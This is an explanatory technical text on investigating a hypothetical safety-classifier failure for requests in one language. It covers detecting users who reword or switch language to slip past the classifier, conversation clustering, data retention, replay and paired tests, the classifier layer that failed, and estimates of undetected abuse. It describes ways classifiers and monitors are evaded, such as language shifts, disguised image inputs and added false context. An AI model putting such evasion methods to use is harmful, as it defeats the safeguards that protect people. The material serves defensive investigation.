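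A sudden change of language or format can mean that a user is probing the classifier for weak spots. But the user may also be bilingual, share the account with a relative or have installed a new program, or a thief may have taken over the account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole AI keys during break-ins and used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Timing helps to separate these explanations. An account that switches language straight after a refusal, then switches back once the request has passed, is harder to explain innocently than one that drifts from one language to another over a month.

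Accounts that share a payment card or network address may all have been opened by one person to get around bans, but they could also belong to a family, a university or the customers of one virtual private network. A single account can also have many users. Tamkin and colleagues found several accounts whose owners were reselling access to Claude without permission. An investigator who treated each of these accounts as one person would have blamed the reseller for requests that other people wrote.

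These signs often occur together because they share a cause, so an investigator should not count them as independent evidence. For example, a pharmacist who rewords a wrongly blocked question until it passes will leave a record of both repeated rewording and a score just below the threshold.

### A test for repeated rewording

Suppose an account rewords a blocked request 10 times, and the score falls from one version to the next 9 times. A simple test compares this with coin tosses. If rises and falls were equally likely at every step, there would be 2^10 = 1,024 equally likely sequences. Ten of them contain exactly nine falls and one contains ten, so

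P(9 or more falls) = (10 + 1) / 1,024 ≈ 1.1%.

If a harmless account has a 1.1% chance of showing the pattern, the pattern looks like fairly strong evidence against a single account that was already under suspicion. It is much weaker evidence when the investigator finds the account by searching for the pattern. Among 100,000 harmless accounts that each reworded a blocked request 10 times, about 1,074 would show the pattern by chance. If another 200 accounts were evading the classifier and all of them showed the pattern, the search would return about 1,274 accounts, and only about 16% of them would be evaders.

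The assumption of equal chances is also wrong, because the series starts with a block and therefore with a high score. Suppose the possible wordings of a harmless question have scores spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8, and the threshold is 0.6. The classifier blocks the wordings that score above 0.6, and these average 0.7. A new wording of the same question will score lower than the blocked one five times out of six, even if the user doesn't know how the classifier works. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme value to be followed by a less extreme one.

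How much this distorts the test depends on which scores the investigator compares. If the user tries ten fresh wordings and the investigator compares each with the original blocked request, the high starting score makes a fall more likely in all ten comparisons. In this example, about 52% of harmless users would have nine or more lower scores. If the investigator instead compares each version with the one just before it, the high starting score has its full effect only on the first comparison. After a low score, the next one is more likely to be higher, so fresh wordings would produce nine falls in fewer than 2 series out of 10,000.

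Real users, however, rarely start afresh each time. They edit the last version and remove whatever seems to have caused the block, so a long run of falls may be common among harmless users as well. They also tend to stop once they succeed, which makes the last step of a successful series a fall from a blocked version to one that passed. Because that fall is guaranteed, the coin-toss probability rises from 1.1% to 10/512, or 2.0%.

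No fixed probability can account for all of this, so the investigator should measure how often harmless users produce the pattern. The comparison group should consist of accounts whose requests human reviewers have confirmed to be harmless. The same version of the classifier should have blocked them at a similar score, on the same subject and in the same language, and they should have reworded their requests about as many times. Suppose 60 of 500 such accounts, or 12%, show nine or more falls in score, compared with 24 of 40 accounts that sought the same harmful content as the reported exchange. Ordinary rewording would explain about 5 of the 40, so some of the 24 were very likely working around the classifier deliberately, though the comparison cannot identify which ones.

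The investigator should choose which pattern to look for before examining the suspects' records, since anyone who tries enough patterns will find one that stands out by chance. Reviewers need the text of a request to confirm that it was harmless, so a service that keeps only classifier scores can't build a comparison group from harmless requests.

### Finding related conversations

All of this assumes the investigator already has a list of accounts to examine. In the hypothetical case, the affected window contains 10 million exchanges, too many for people to read. A search for exact copies would miss reworded requests. Companies therefore use language models to group conversations by meaning.

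Anthropic announced such a system, Clio, in December 2024. Tamkin and colleagues describe how it works:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. The program counts simpler features, such as the number of messages, directly.
2. A second model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
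3. A standard method called k-means sorts the embeddings into groups, placing each one with the nearest of *k* centres and moving the centres until the groups settle.
4. Another model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and a short description. Clio then arranges the groups under broader headings.

A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that price, covering the hypothetical window would cost about $4,900 if each exchange were a separate conversation.

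Clio assigned 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. That figure measures how well Clio sorts ordinary topics. An investigator can't infer from it what share of abuse Clio would find, because abuse is rarer and often disguised.

The examples from real traffic are more relevant, although they don't give a detection rate either. In one case, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but an investigation of the accounts found coordinated abuse. Several of the attempts Clio grouped together used formats that simple text matching would have missed. For safety work, Anthropic switches off the rule that discards small groups and allows a few authorised staff to trace results back to accounts. Staff review suspicious groups, and Anthropic does not ban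 accounts based on a grouping alone.

Clio can also help find a classifier's weak spots. Tamkin and colleagues had a Claude model rate how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5, and compared the average rating in each group with the share of conversations that the safety classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so the two measures broadly agreed, but each explained only about half of the variation in the other across groups. Groups with high ratings and few flags may contain conversations that the classifiers should have flagged. The researchers used this comparison to find that the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit content, a bias of the kind suspected in language B. But they treated the model's ratings as correct, so the comparison won't reveal any blind spot that the model and the classifiers share. A missing flag also doesn't prove that the user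 got a harmful answer, because the main model may have refused.

The method is weakest for rare events. Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. An investigator who finds no group around the reported exchange can conclude only that there was probably no large, uniform campaign.

Anthropic still uses the system, which it renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026. In a pilot that year, METR and research groups at Stanford and Oxford each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. In its guidance for them, Anthropic warns that the descriptions sometimes "assume the worst", partly because the instructions slightly favour descriptions that clearly name harmful behaviour. If a question requires the model to name a problem in every conversation, the model will find one in ordinary conversations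 too. Anthropic recommends allowing the answer "nothing notable", or grouping only conversations that a separate classifier has flagged. After an incident, if the investigator uses the classifier under investigation to select conversations, the sample will leave out everything that classifier missed.

### Privacy against evidence

The records investigators use to recognise evasion also contain users' medical questions, legal problems and business plans. Summaries reduce this exposure but don't remove it. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a local copy of Clio that added planted conversations and recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the artificial conversations it targeted. Anthropic considers this very difficult to do in its real system, since an outsider doesn't know when a study is running and few planted conversations would survive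 random sampling. It also reports that testers from Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results and failed. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit did not consider a malicious researcher, or a researcher's acquaintance, who plants conversations. Their result also matters for abuse investigations because an abuser's own text can influence the model that summarises it, so staff should read some of the original conversations before relying on a summary.

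The simplest protection is to delete the text quickly or never store it, since text that was never stored can't leak from the provider. Many business customers want this protection, especially in regulated industries. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, some operate under strict rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and others would have to notify all their own customers if a new company stored their data.

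Anthropic argues that the most sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each exchange and then discards it will miss the connection. It therefore began keeping business customers' exchanges with Fable 5 for 30 days when it released the model in June 2026. Anthropic's *Covered Models* now sets 30 days as the default minimum for the Fable and Mythos models and allows longer storage for safety investigations and legal duties. OpenAI by default keeps logs from its developer service for up to 30 days to monitor abuse. These logs may include prompts, answers and classifier outputs, and OpenAI can keep them longer to protect its services or other people from harm.

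A 30-day retention period can be too short. If people could use the weakness for 90 days and the company learns of it on the last day, the records for the first 60 days are gone. Those would have been the most informative, because someone looking for a weak spot would have tried different approaches early on and might later have used only the one that worked. The remaining records could look like those of an ordinary speaker of language B. A company therefore has to stop routine deletion as soon as it opens an investigation, since it loses the oldest remaining day of records with each day it waits.

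In August 2026, OpenAI proposed a compromise in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*. OpenAI agrees with Anthropic that some misuse, including repeated probing of safeguards and coordination between accounts, becomes visible only across several exchanges. Its system, Private Safety Processing, looks for such patterns automatically while the text stays in storage that the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under encryption keys that the customer holds. Anthropic soon announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with a phased rollout from autumn 2026. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models without Anthropic retaining their text. The real-time classifiers still run on that traffic, but Anthropic has no stored text to search for anything they miss.

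| Arrangement | Who stores the text | What the provider can examine after an incident |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default for developers | OpenAI, for up to 30 days | Logged text and classifier outputs from that period |
| OpenAI, zero data retention | Not OpenAI | No customer text |
| OpenAI, Private Safety Processing with zero data retention | The customer | The category and severity of alerts, plus any text the customer shares |
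| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI, for flagged content | Only what its classifiers flagged |
| Anthropic, default for Fable and Mythos models | Anthropic, for at least 30 days | Text from that period |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with customer storage | The customer | Automated analysis of recent traffic, with flags sent to the customer |

OpenAI can impose Safety Retention on particular customers to investigate or prevent severe risks. It stores content that classifiers have flagged as a possible violation, so it may preserve nothing about the violations they missed. Another option, Private Retention, may keep a sample of requests as well as flagged content, though OpenAI's staff cannot normally read either. If the sample is random, it will contain some of the missed violations, and a stronger automated classifier could find them.

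When only the customer stores the conversations and only the provider has the classifier, an investigation needs both of them. This can work well when someone has stolen an honest customer's key, because both sides want to know what happened. It works badly when the customer is the abuser and can decline to share the conversations. If the same template appears at several customers, the provider may see only similar alerts, and each customer may see only its own conversations.

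Neither company's announcement reports how much misuse its system detects. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* notes that OpenAI gave few details about how it would handle false positives, but OpenAI says customers can investigate alerts in their own systems and choose to share information in an appeal. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists appeals and incidents among the challenges of such designs.

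Some companies want more control than either arrangement offers, and *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) reports that more of them are looking to open models. A company that runs an open model on its own computers can hold both the text and the classifier, so it can investigate without a provider's help, provided it has kept the records. In the other arrangements, the customer and the provider need to agree before an incident on how long the customer will store the text and when the customer will share it. Microsoft likewise advises companies to settle the balance between privacy and investigation in advance, because the decision is no easier during an incident.

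## Replay and paired tests on the incident's requests

Usage records show what an account asked for and what the classifier decided. They don't show whether the classifier would have blocked a request in English if it was sent only in another language. To find out, an investigator has to experiment with the saved classifier. In a replay, the investigator runs the recorded requests through it again. In a paired test, the investigator also runs versions of those requests that differ in one feature, such as language.

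### Restoring the system of the day

A replay takes five steps:

1. Restore the classifier version, threshold, policy text and prompt template that the service used when it handled the exchange.
2. Rebuild the classifier's exact input, including any earlier messages or documents that the service sent along, and cut it off where the service would have cut it off.
3. Run some ordinary exchanges from the same day and check that their scores match the log.
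4. Run the incident's requests, together with the recorded answers if the classifier also reads answers.
5. Repeat each run several times if the verdicts vary.

The third step is easy to skip, but it can catch a faulty restoration. If the restored classifier gives ordinary exchanges different scores than they originally received, something in the restoration is wrong, and its result on the reported request is of little use.

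Small differences in the policy text can change a classifier's verdict on replay. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) examines language models that judge content against a written policy. Adding irrelevant details to the policy, such as version numbers and notes from a review committee, changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, depending on the model, mostly from safe to unsafe. If an investigator restores June's policy with a new document header, the old classifier could therefore block a request that it let through in June.

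*Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight safety judges under attack and fixed each judge's version so that a vendor's update could not change the results partway through. A company that rents its classifier from a vendor can do the same after an incident only if the vendor still offers the old version.

### Stable and occasional misses

An unchanged classifier may give different verdicts on the same text. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured this for automatic judges that label chatbot replies safe or unsafe. They had most of the judges score the same replies three times. The three verdicts disagreed 0.5% of the time for GPT-4o-mini, 1.5% for the guard model gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and 4.8% for a DeepSeek chat model. When they then added text around the replies, no addition changed more than 3.5% of the DeepSeek model's verdicts.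 This was less than the 4.8% disagreement on unchanged replies, so they drew no conclusion about the model's weaknesses.

A whole system usually varies more than its classifier, because the main model writes a new answer each time. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B received 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. For 32% of the prompts, the model switched between refusing and complying at least once. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* uses ten runs per prompt, a number chosen after a simulation. The pattern built into the simulated data accounted for 24% of the variation in the results with one run and 73% with ten. The paper also reports that models' responses were less consistent in less widely used languages, so a request in language B may need more repeats than one in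 English.

After ten runs, the investigator can sort the incident's requests. If the threshold is 0.5, a request that scores between 0.41 and 0.44 every time is a stable miss, while one that scores between 0.47 and 0.56 and passes in two of the ten runs is an occasional miss.

Whether a miss is stable or occasional affects what to look for next. The wording of a stable miss works reliably for anyone who has it, so it can spread from one person to many. With an occasional miss that passes one time in five, a user would be blocked four times on average before the first success, and those blocks should be in the log. Zhou and colleagues found stable misses in Llama Guard 4. Adding one sentence of false context changed 12.3% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", and nearly all of these errors recurred in all three repeats.

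### When the replay fails to reproduce the miss

If the classifier blocks the reported request on replay, the report may still be true. Suppose the request passes 5% of the time. The chance that ten replays are all blocked is then 0.95^10, or about 60%. The investigator would need 59 blocks in a row to be 95% confident that the pass rate is below 5%. Someone who sent the request 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting it through at least once.

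A failed reproduction is more informative if the classifier always gives the same score to the same input. In that case the investigator can compare the replay with the log:

- If the log holds a score of 0.42 and the replay gives 0.71, the investigator has restored the wrong version or rebuilt the wrong input.
- If both scores are 0.71 and the user still received the answer, the classifier recognised the harm but the service did not act on the verdict.
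- If the log holds no score, the classifier may never have run, and the replay shows only what it would have done.

A successful reproduction proves that the saved classifier misses the request, but only the log can establish whether the classifier ran on the original exchange.

### Building the pairs

If the replay confirms that the classifier consistently misses the reported request in language B, the investigator still doesn't know whether the language caused the miss. Blocking an English translation of the request would suggest that it did, but rewording the request in language B might have changed the verdict too. Measuring a language bias therefore requires many pairs of requests and their translations.

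Paired tests can falsely suggest a language bias if they use only requests that the classifier missed during the incident. Suppose a classifier has no language bias and misses 10% of harmful requests at random in both English and language B. Investigators collect 50 requests that it missed in language B and translate them into English. The classifier will catch about 45 of the English versions. All 45 differences point the same way, so they look like overwhelming evidence of bias. This is the same regression to the mean that affects reworded requests. The investigator should therefore choose harmful requests without regard to the classifier's verdict, and include requests from the incident only if the blocked ones have the same chance of selection as those that passed.

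Each pair should differ in one feature. In an exchange "in language B", the request, the documents that the service retrieved and the answer may all be in that language, and each may have a different effect. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, varied these separately for AI models that can fetch web pages. Translating only the harmful request raised the share of requests for which the model agreed to fetch the page from 46.9% in English to an average of 67.4% in six other languages. Translating only the page produced no consistent increase in harmful answers. Requiring the answer in the page's language raised the share of harmful answers from 50.3% to 57.4% in four commercial models. The study concerns the models' own decisions, not a separate classifier, but its design suits a classifier equally well. Kang and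 colleagues found that guard models also perform differently across subjects and between single messages and conversations, so both versions in a pair need the same subject and format.

Reviewers then have to confirm that the two versions are equally harmful. They should know both languages and rate each version without seeing the classifier's verdict. *Lost in Translation?* (2026), which compares harms across languages, used machine translation to put 280 prompts into five Indian languages. Student reviewers fluent in each language then compared all 1,400 translations with the originals and corrected them. Checking 200 pairs this way is little enough work to finish during an incident, if the company can find people who speak language B. Engineers can reuse the pairs to test a repair.

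### Counting the verdicts

In the hypothetical case, the investigator prepares 200 harmful requests in English and language B and runs all 400 versions through the saved classifier.

| | Caught in language B | Missed in language B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught in English | 150 | 36 | 186 |
| Missed in English | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Total | 154 | 46 | 200 |

The classifier misses 14 of the 200 English versions (7%) and 46 of the 200 versions in language B (23%). The investigator can use McNemar's test, which compares two sets of verdicts on the same items, to judge whether chance could produce this difference.

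The test ignores the 160 pairs on which the verdicts agree, because they carry no information about which language does worse. That leaves 40 pairs. If language made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to fall either way, and the split would be close to 20 and 20. The actual split is 36 and 4, so the statistic is

(36 − 4)² / (36 + 4) = 1,024 / 40 = 25.6.

When language makes no difference, a value above 3.84 occurs about one time in 20, and a value of 25.6 or higher occurs less than one time in a million. Other studies apply the same form of the test to safety verdicts. *Scam2Prompt* (2025), for example, uses it to compare how safely pairs of models respond to the same prompts.

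With few pairs, the formula is only an approximation, and counting the possible splits directly is better. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains this exact version with an example of 20 items, where eight differ in one direction and one in the other. The probability of a split at least that uneven by chance is 20/512, or 3.9%, whereas the formula would give about 2%. To get below 5%, an investigator needs at least six differing pairs, all in the same direction. If one pair in five differs, as in the hypothetical case, a set of 30 pairs would contain only about six that differ.

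An investigator who runs each version ten times should reduce those runs to one majority verdict per version. Counting them as 2,000 pairs would raise the statistic to 256 without adding any requests. Any remaining random variation will tend to add differing pairs equally in both directions, so it can hide a weak bias but will rarely produce a split like 36 to 4.

The test shows that the miss rates in the two languages differ, but not by how much. The difference is 16 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 6 points. The table also shows that of the 46 requests the classifier missed in language B, it would have caught 36 in English. So if the reported request resembles the test set, there is about a 78% chance that the classifier would have blocked it in English.

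### Translation errors and other confounds

If translation removes the harm from a request, the classifier is right to let it through, but the investigator counts a miss. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes several ways this happens. Translation systems sometimes softened the request or reduced it to a summary. One returned a refusal in Swahili instead of a translation, and an English keyword check did not detect it. Another got stuck repeating text in more than 27% of its Yoruba output. The developers used a language model to check whether translations had kept their harmful intent, but they switched this check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba because the models could not judge those languages reliably. Human review is therefore most important in languages like these, where a bias is also most likely.

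The investigator can calculate how many bad translations would overturn the result. If 24 of the 36 requests caught only in English were faulty pairs, the remaining split of 12 to 4 would give a statistic of 4.0, still just above the 3.84 threshold. A 25th faulty pair would bring the statistic below it. Reviewers should recheck all 40 differing pairs, not only the 36 that support the finding of bias, because discarding pairs from one side alone would distort the split.

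Published evidence suggests that translation errors usually explain only a small part of such gaps. Nawal and colleagues found that requests in Igbo raised the share of pages fetched by 27.5 percentage points over English. The gap was still 23.3 points when they kept only the translations that passed the strictest check. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, translation quality accounted for about 1% of the variation in how much harder particular prompts were for models to handle safely in another language. Both results concern the models' own behaviour, and a set of 200 requests could still be badly translated.

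Smaller studies often can't separate the causes. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports 35 unsafe responses to 375 prompts in five languages, and none to 75 prompts in English. It states that the experiment can't show how much of the gap is due to translation errors, classifier noise, too little training data or cultural framing. Its 24% rate for a group of prompts in Yoruba rests on six responses that a machine labelled and no Yoruba speaker checked.

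An easy check is to translate the text back into English and compare it with the original. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) did this for nine languages and scored the overlap in wording, to see whether poor translation alone could explain its results. The method finds garbled text quickly, but it is less good at finding a request that has kept most of its words and lost the one that made it dangerous.

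A better safeguard is to translate in both directions. Half of the 200 pairs could start as English requests and half as requests that speakers of language B wrote themselves. If translation tends to soften requests, it will exaggerate the bias in the first half, where the language B versions are the translations, and understate it in the second. A similar gap in both halves is therefore unlikely to come from translation. Starting from language B also captures how its speakers actually write. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compares translated prompts with prompts adapted to the local culture and finds that the adapted ones expose failures that translation alone misses. A test that uses only translated English requests may therefore understate the weakness that a native speaker could find.

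Testing the whole system instead of the classifier adds another confound, because a harmless answer in language B may mean that the main model refused or didn't understand the request. Nawal and colleagues checked harmless answers from four small models that had to reply in Chinese or Hindi. Only 40.0% were real refusals. In another 51.5%, the model blamed language difficulties or gave an unusable answer. Larger models may have less trouble. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* reports an incomprehension rate of 2.2% in the Grok models, the only family in which the researchers suspected a problem. The investigator can avoid this confound by comparing the classifier's verdicts directly.

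The investigator should also run harmless pairs. If harmless requests in language B also score lower than their English versions, the classifier scores the whole language lower, and a lower threshold for language B might correct much of the problem. If only harmful requests score lower, the classifier has trouble recognising harm in that language, and a lower threshold would cause many more false alarms.

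### From a bias to its exploitation

The paired test showed that the classifier is more likely to miss abuse in language B. To find out whether people exploited this weakness, the investigator has to look at where the abuse occurred.

The earlier estimate that language B would supply 3.9% of misses used assumed miss rates. With the measured rates, and harmful requests still spread like ordinary traffic, its share of the abuse that passed would be

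0.01 × 0.23 / (0.01 × 0.23 + 0.99 × 0.07) ≈ 3.2%.

Suppose that 40 of the first 100 confirmed cases are in language B, about twelve times as many as the bias alone would predict. Before looking for a motive, the investigator should check how the company found those 100 cases. If staff began with the reported exchange and searched for similar ones, they would find many in language B. The comparison is fair only if the search was equally likely to find harmful exchanges in every language. The investigator should also count accounts. If one account produced 35 of the 40 cases, the concentration in language B is evidence about one person.

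If the concentration remains after these checks, the explanation could also be that the abusers simply speak language B. By the same formula, language B must have supplied about 17% of all harmful attempts to supply 40% of the abuse that passed, and the bias accounts for the rest of the increase. That 17% is still 17 times language B's share of ordinary traffic, but a single local fraud ring could produce it.

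Four further pieces of evidence would help to decide between the two:

- **Harmless requests from the same accounts.** People who simply speak language B will normally use it for other things. If the 40 cases came from 25 accounts and 21 of these made their harmless requests in another language, native speakers can account for only a few. Accounts with no harmless requests give no answer either way.
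- **Attempts before the weakness existed.** If an update introduced the bias in June, a ring of native speakers would have been sending harmful requests in language B in May as well, and the classifier would have blocked most of them. A sharp rise after June points to people who had discovered the weakness, unless the ring itself was new.
- **Other weak languages.** If the classifier is equally weak in language C, people looking for weak spots may have used that too. Speakers of language B would have no reason to.
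- **Blocked attempts.** At the measured miss rates, 40 passes in language B imply about 134 blocks, and 60 passes in other languages imply about 797. Language B should therefore supply about 14% of confirmed harmful blocks. A much lower share would mean that abusers in language B succeeded more often than the language alone explains, perhaps because they were reusing a wording that they knew would pass.

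Signs of intent in individual accounts, such as switching language right after a refusal, can then show which users were exploiting the bias.

### Finding the layer that failed

In a service with both input and output classifiers, a harmful answer reaches the user only if the main model doesn't refuse and neither classifier blocks it. A refusal on replay could have come from any of these three layers. To tell them apart, the investigator has to count each layer's refusals separately and then see what changes when a layer is missing.

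Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, show how misleading a combined count can be. They placed WildGuard, a guard model that reads only text, in front of two open models that accept both images and text. When the guard blocked a request, the system returned a fixed refusal text without running the main model. The researchers could therefore count the guard's blocks by searching for that exact text, and use a separate judge to find the main model's refusals among the remaining answers. They ran 100 harmful prompts in each condition.

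| What the guard received | Guard's blocks | Main model's refusals | Guard's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder text, with the request in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as an attacker would send it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The guard was the same throughout, and only its input changed. In the image condition it never received the image, so its results there don't show that it detects harm poorly. It also blocked none of 200 harmless requests that the researchers sent as images. Investigators can use this pattern to test for a coverage gap. If a classifier blocks some harmless requests on one route and nothing on another, it is probably not reading traffic on the second.

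The 99% result can't occur in a real service, since a classifier that could read the plain request would already have defeated the disguise. But investigators can reproduce it by accident if they decode a disguised request or translate it into English to understand it, then replay the readable version. The classifier will probably block that version, and they may wrongly conclude that the original report was false. A replay therefore has to use the text that the classifier received.

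The guard's share of refusals also doesn't measure how much harm it prevented, because the main model might have refused the same requests without it. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared each result with a run in which the guard was off. With the disguised requests, the guard blocked 28 to 30 prompts out of 100, but the number of harmful answers fell by only 9 to 20. For the image gap, the number of harmful answers depended almost entirely on the main model. One model gave 7 harmful answers with the guard on and 8 with it off, while the other gave 59 and 60. The same gap could therefore go unnoticed in one product and cause a serious incident in another.

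The investigator can apply this method to the 200 pairs, using an isolated copy of the service because the main model may write harmful answers when the classifiers are off. Suppose the classifier in the earlier table screens requests and a second classifier screens outputs. The investigator switches off each one separately, then both together, and counts the harmful answers that would have reached a user.

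| Layers switched on | Harmful answers, English | Harmful answers, language B |
|---|---|---|
| Main model only | 80 | 84 |
| Main model and input classifier | 6 | 20 |
| Main model and output classifier | 16 | 18 |
| All three | 2 | 5 |

The main model alone does about equally well in both languages, and so does the output classifier, which stops roughly 80% of the harmful answers in each. The language bias is in the input classifier, which stops 74 of 80 in English but only 64 of 84 in language B. With all three layers on, 2 harmful answers get through in English and 5 in language B, a difference that could easily be chance. A test of the whole system would have missed the weakness because the output classifier stopped most of what the input classifier let through. Anyone who also found a way past the output classifier would have exposed it.

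In some systems, such as Anthropic's, a lighter classifier selects which exchanges go to a stronger one. The investigator can bypass this step and send every exchange straight to the stronger classifier. If the stronger classifier blocks the reported exchange, the lighter one was at fault for not passing it on.

Even the parts that seem unlikely to matter are worth testing. Zhang and colleagues also studied a defence that asks the main model whether its own answer is harmful and, if so, has it write a new one. They gave one stage at a time the plain request instead of the disguised one, expecting this to make the most difference at the harm check. It made no significant difference there in any of four conditions. At the stage that rewrote the answer, it reduced harmful answers by 18 and 26 points in the two conditions where the full change had a large effect. In one of these, the single stage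 appeared to account for 113% of the full effect, because the researchers measured the two effects in separate runs and the system's output varies. The contributions of separate layers need not add up to the total, and small differences between them need more runs to confirm.

The fault may also lie in the instructions given to a classifier. Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini as a judge under two sets of grading instructions. A particular addition to harmful replies changed 19.9% of its correct verdicts to "safe" under one set, but only 1.7% under the other, which told it to ignore tone and framing. An investigator who had tested only the first set might have blamed the model and recommended retraining it, when new instructions would have removed most of these errors.

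## Estimating how much abuse went undetected

A paired test measures how often a classifier misses harmful requests. The number it missed in the affected window also depends on how many such requests people sent, which can't be measured with a prepared test set. The investigator has to search the stored traffic again and then estimate how many harmful requests that search missed.

In the hypothetical case, the company still has the text of the nearly 10 million exchanges that the old classifier let through. It rescans them with a stronger detector, which flags 3,000. Reviewers read all 3,000 and confirm that 1,200 are harmful. The company can report 1,200 only as a minimum, because that count excludes any harmful exchanges that the new detector also missed.

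Social media companies have the same problem. Facebook (2021) reported that its proactive rate, the share of removed hate speech that it had found itself, was over 97%, but that this rate doesn't show what it missed. To measure that, it uses prevalence, the estimated share of all views that were of violating content. Meta's *Precision* measures the accuracy of removals, which doesn't reveal misses either. The rescan's precision is 1,200 out of 3,000, or 40%, whether the window contained 1,500 harmful exchanges or 15,000.

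### Blind spots that two detectors share

A rescan covers only traffic that the old classifier let through, so the new detector has to catch harmful requests that the old one missed. Its catch rate on a general test set can badly overstate how well it does this. Suppose engineers run both on 1,000 harmful test requests. The old classifier misses 100 and the new detector misses 50, so the new one catches 95%. If their mistakes were unrelated, the new detector would miss about 5 of the old classifier's 100. If it misses 20 of them instead, it will find about 80% of the abuse in the rescanned traffic. If it misses 50 of them, it will find only about half.

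A new detector with exactly the same bias as the old classifier would find none of the abuse that the classifier missed because of that bias. This could happen if engineers trained the detector on the classifier's verdicts, since the missed exchanges would be labeled harmless in the training data.

Even models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had language models choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. Two earlier papers, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), found that errors become more alike as models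 improve.

The studies disagree about whether it helps to choose a second detector from a different developer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports more similar errors among models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference, with an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 between three Gemini models. The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one. A weaker model may therefore be a useful second detector because it makes different mistakes, even though it makes more of them. Using a different technique doesn't guarantee different mistakes, however. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of automated judge.

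None of these studies tested safety classifiers on harmful requests, so the investigator should measure the overlap directly, by running the new detector on the requests that the old classifier missed in the paired test (46 in language B and 14 in English). If the new detector catches 12 of the 14 but only 23 of the 46, the rescan will undercount abuse more in language B than in English, and language B is where the investigator most needs a good count.

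### Correcting the count for the detector's errors

The usual correction comes from epidemiology. Rogan and Gladen showed in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease, and worked out the adjustment. For a rescan it is

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

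- The true rate is the share of rescanned exchanges that are harmful.
- The flagged rate is the share that the detector flags, here 3,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.0003.
- Sensitivity is another name for recall, the share of harmful exchanges that the detector flags.
- Specificity is the share of harmless exchanges that it leaves alone, or one minus its false-alarm rate.

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive the formula by separating the flags into correct ones and false alarms:

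flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving this equation for the true rate gives the formula above. With a sensitivity of 0.8, the estimated rate in the hypothetical case depends almost entirely on the fourth and fifth decimal places of the specificity.

| Specificity | False alarms expected | Estimated harmful exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9997 | 3,000 | 0 |
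| 0.99982 | 1,800 | 1,500 |
| 0.9999 | 1,000 | 2,500 |

All three specificities are excellent by ordinary standards. But almost all the traffic is harmless, so even a tiny false-alarm rate produces as many flags as the abuse does. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest. When 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false.

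A prepared test set can rarely measure specificity this precisely. In 10,000 harmless exchanges, a detector with a specificity of 0.9999 would raise one false alarm on average and a detector with 0.9997 would raise three, a difference that chance could easily produce. To measure a false-alarm rate of 0.018% to within a tenth of its value, engineers would need about two million exchanges known to be harmless.

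Small validation sets make corrected estimates unreliable even when the condition is much more common. Edwards and colleagues correct a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. Their corrected figure is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from zero to almost 10%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, which was estimated from 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive. If a second had tested positive, the corrected estimate would have been negative. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimates the specificity for one film catalogue from three examples, and three of the four corrected rates are negative.

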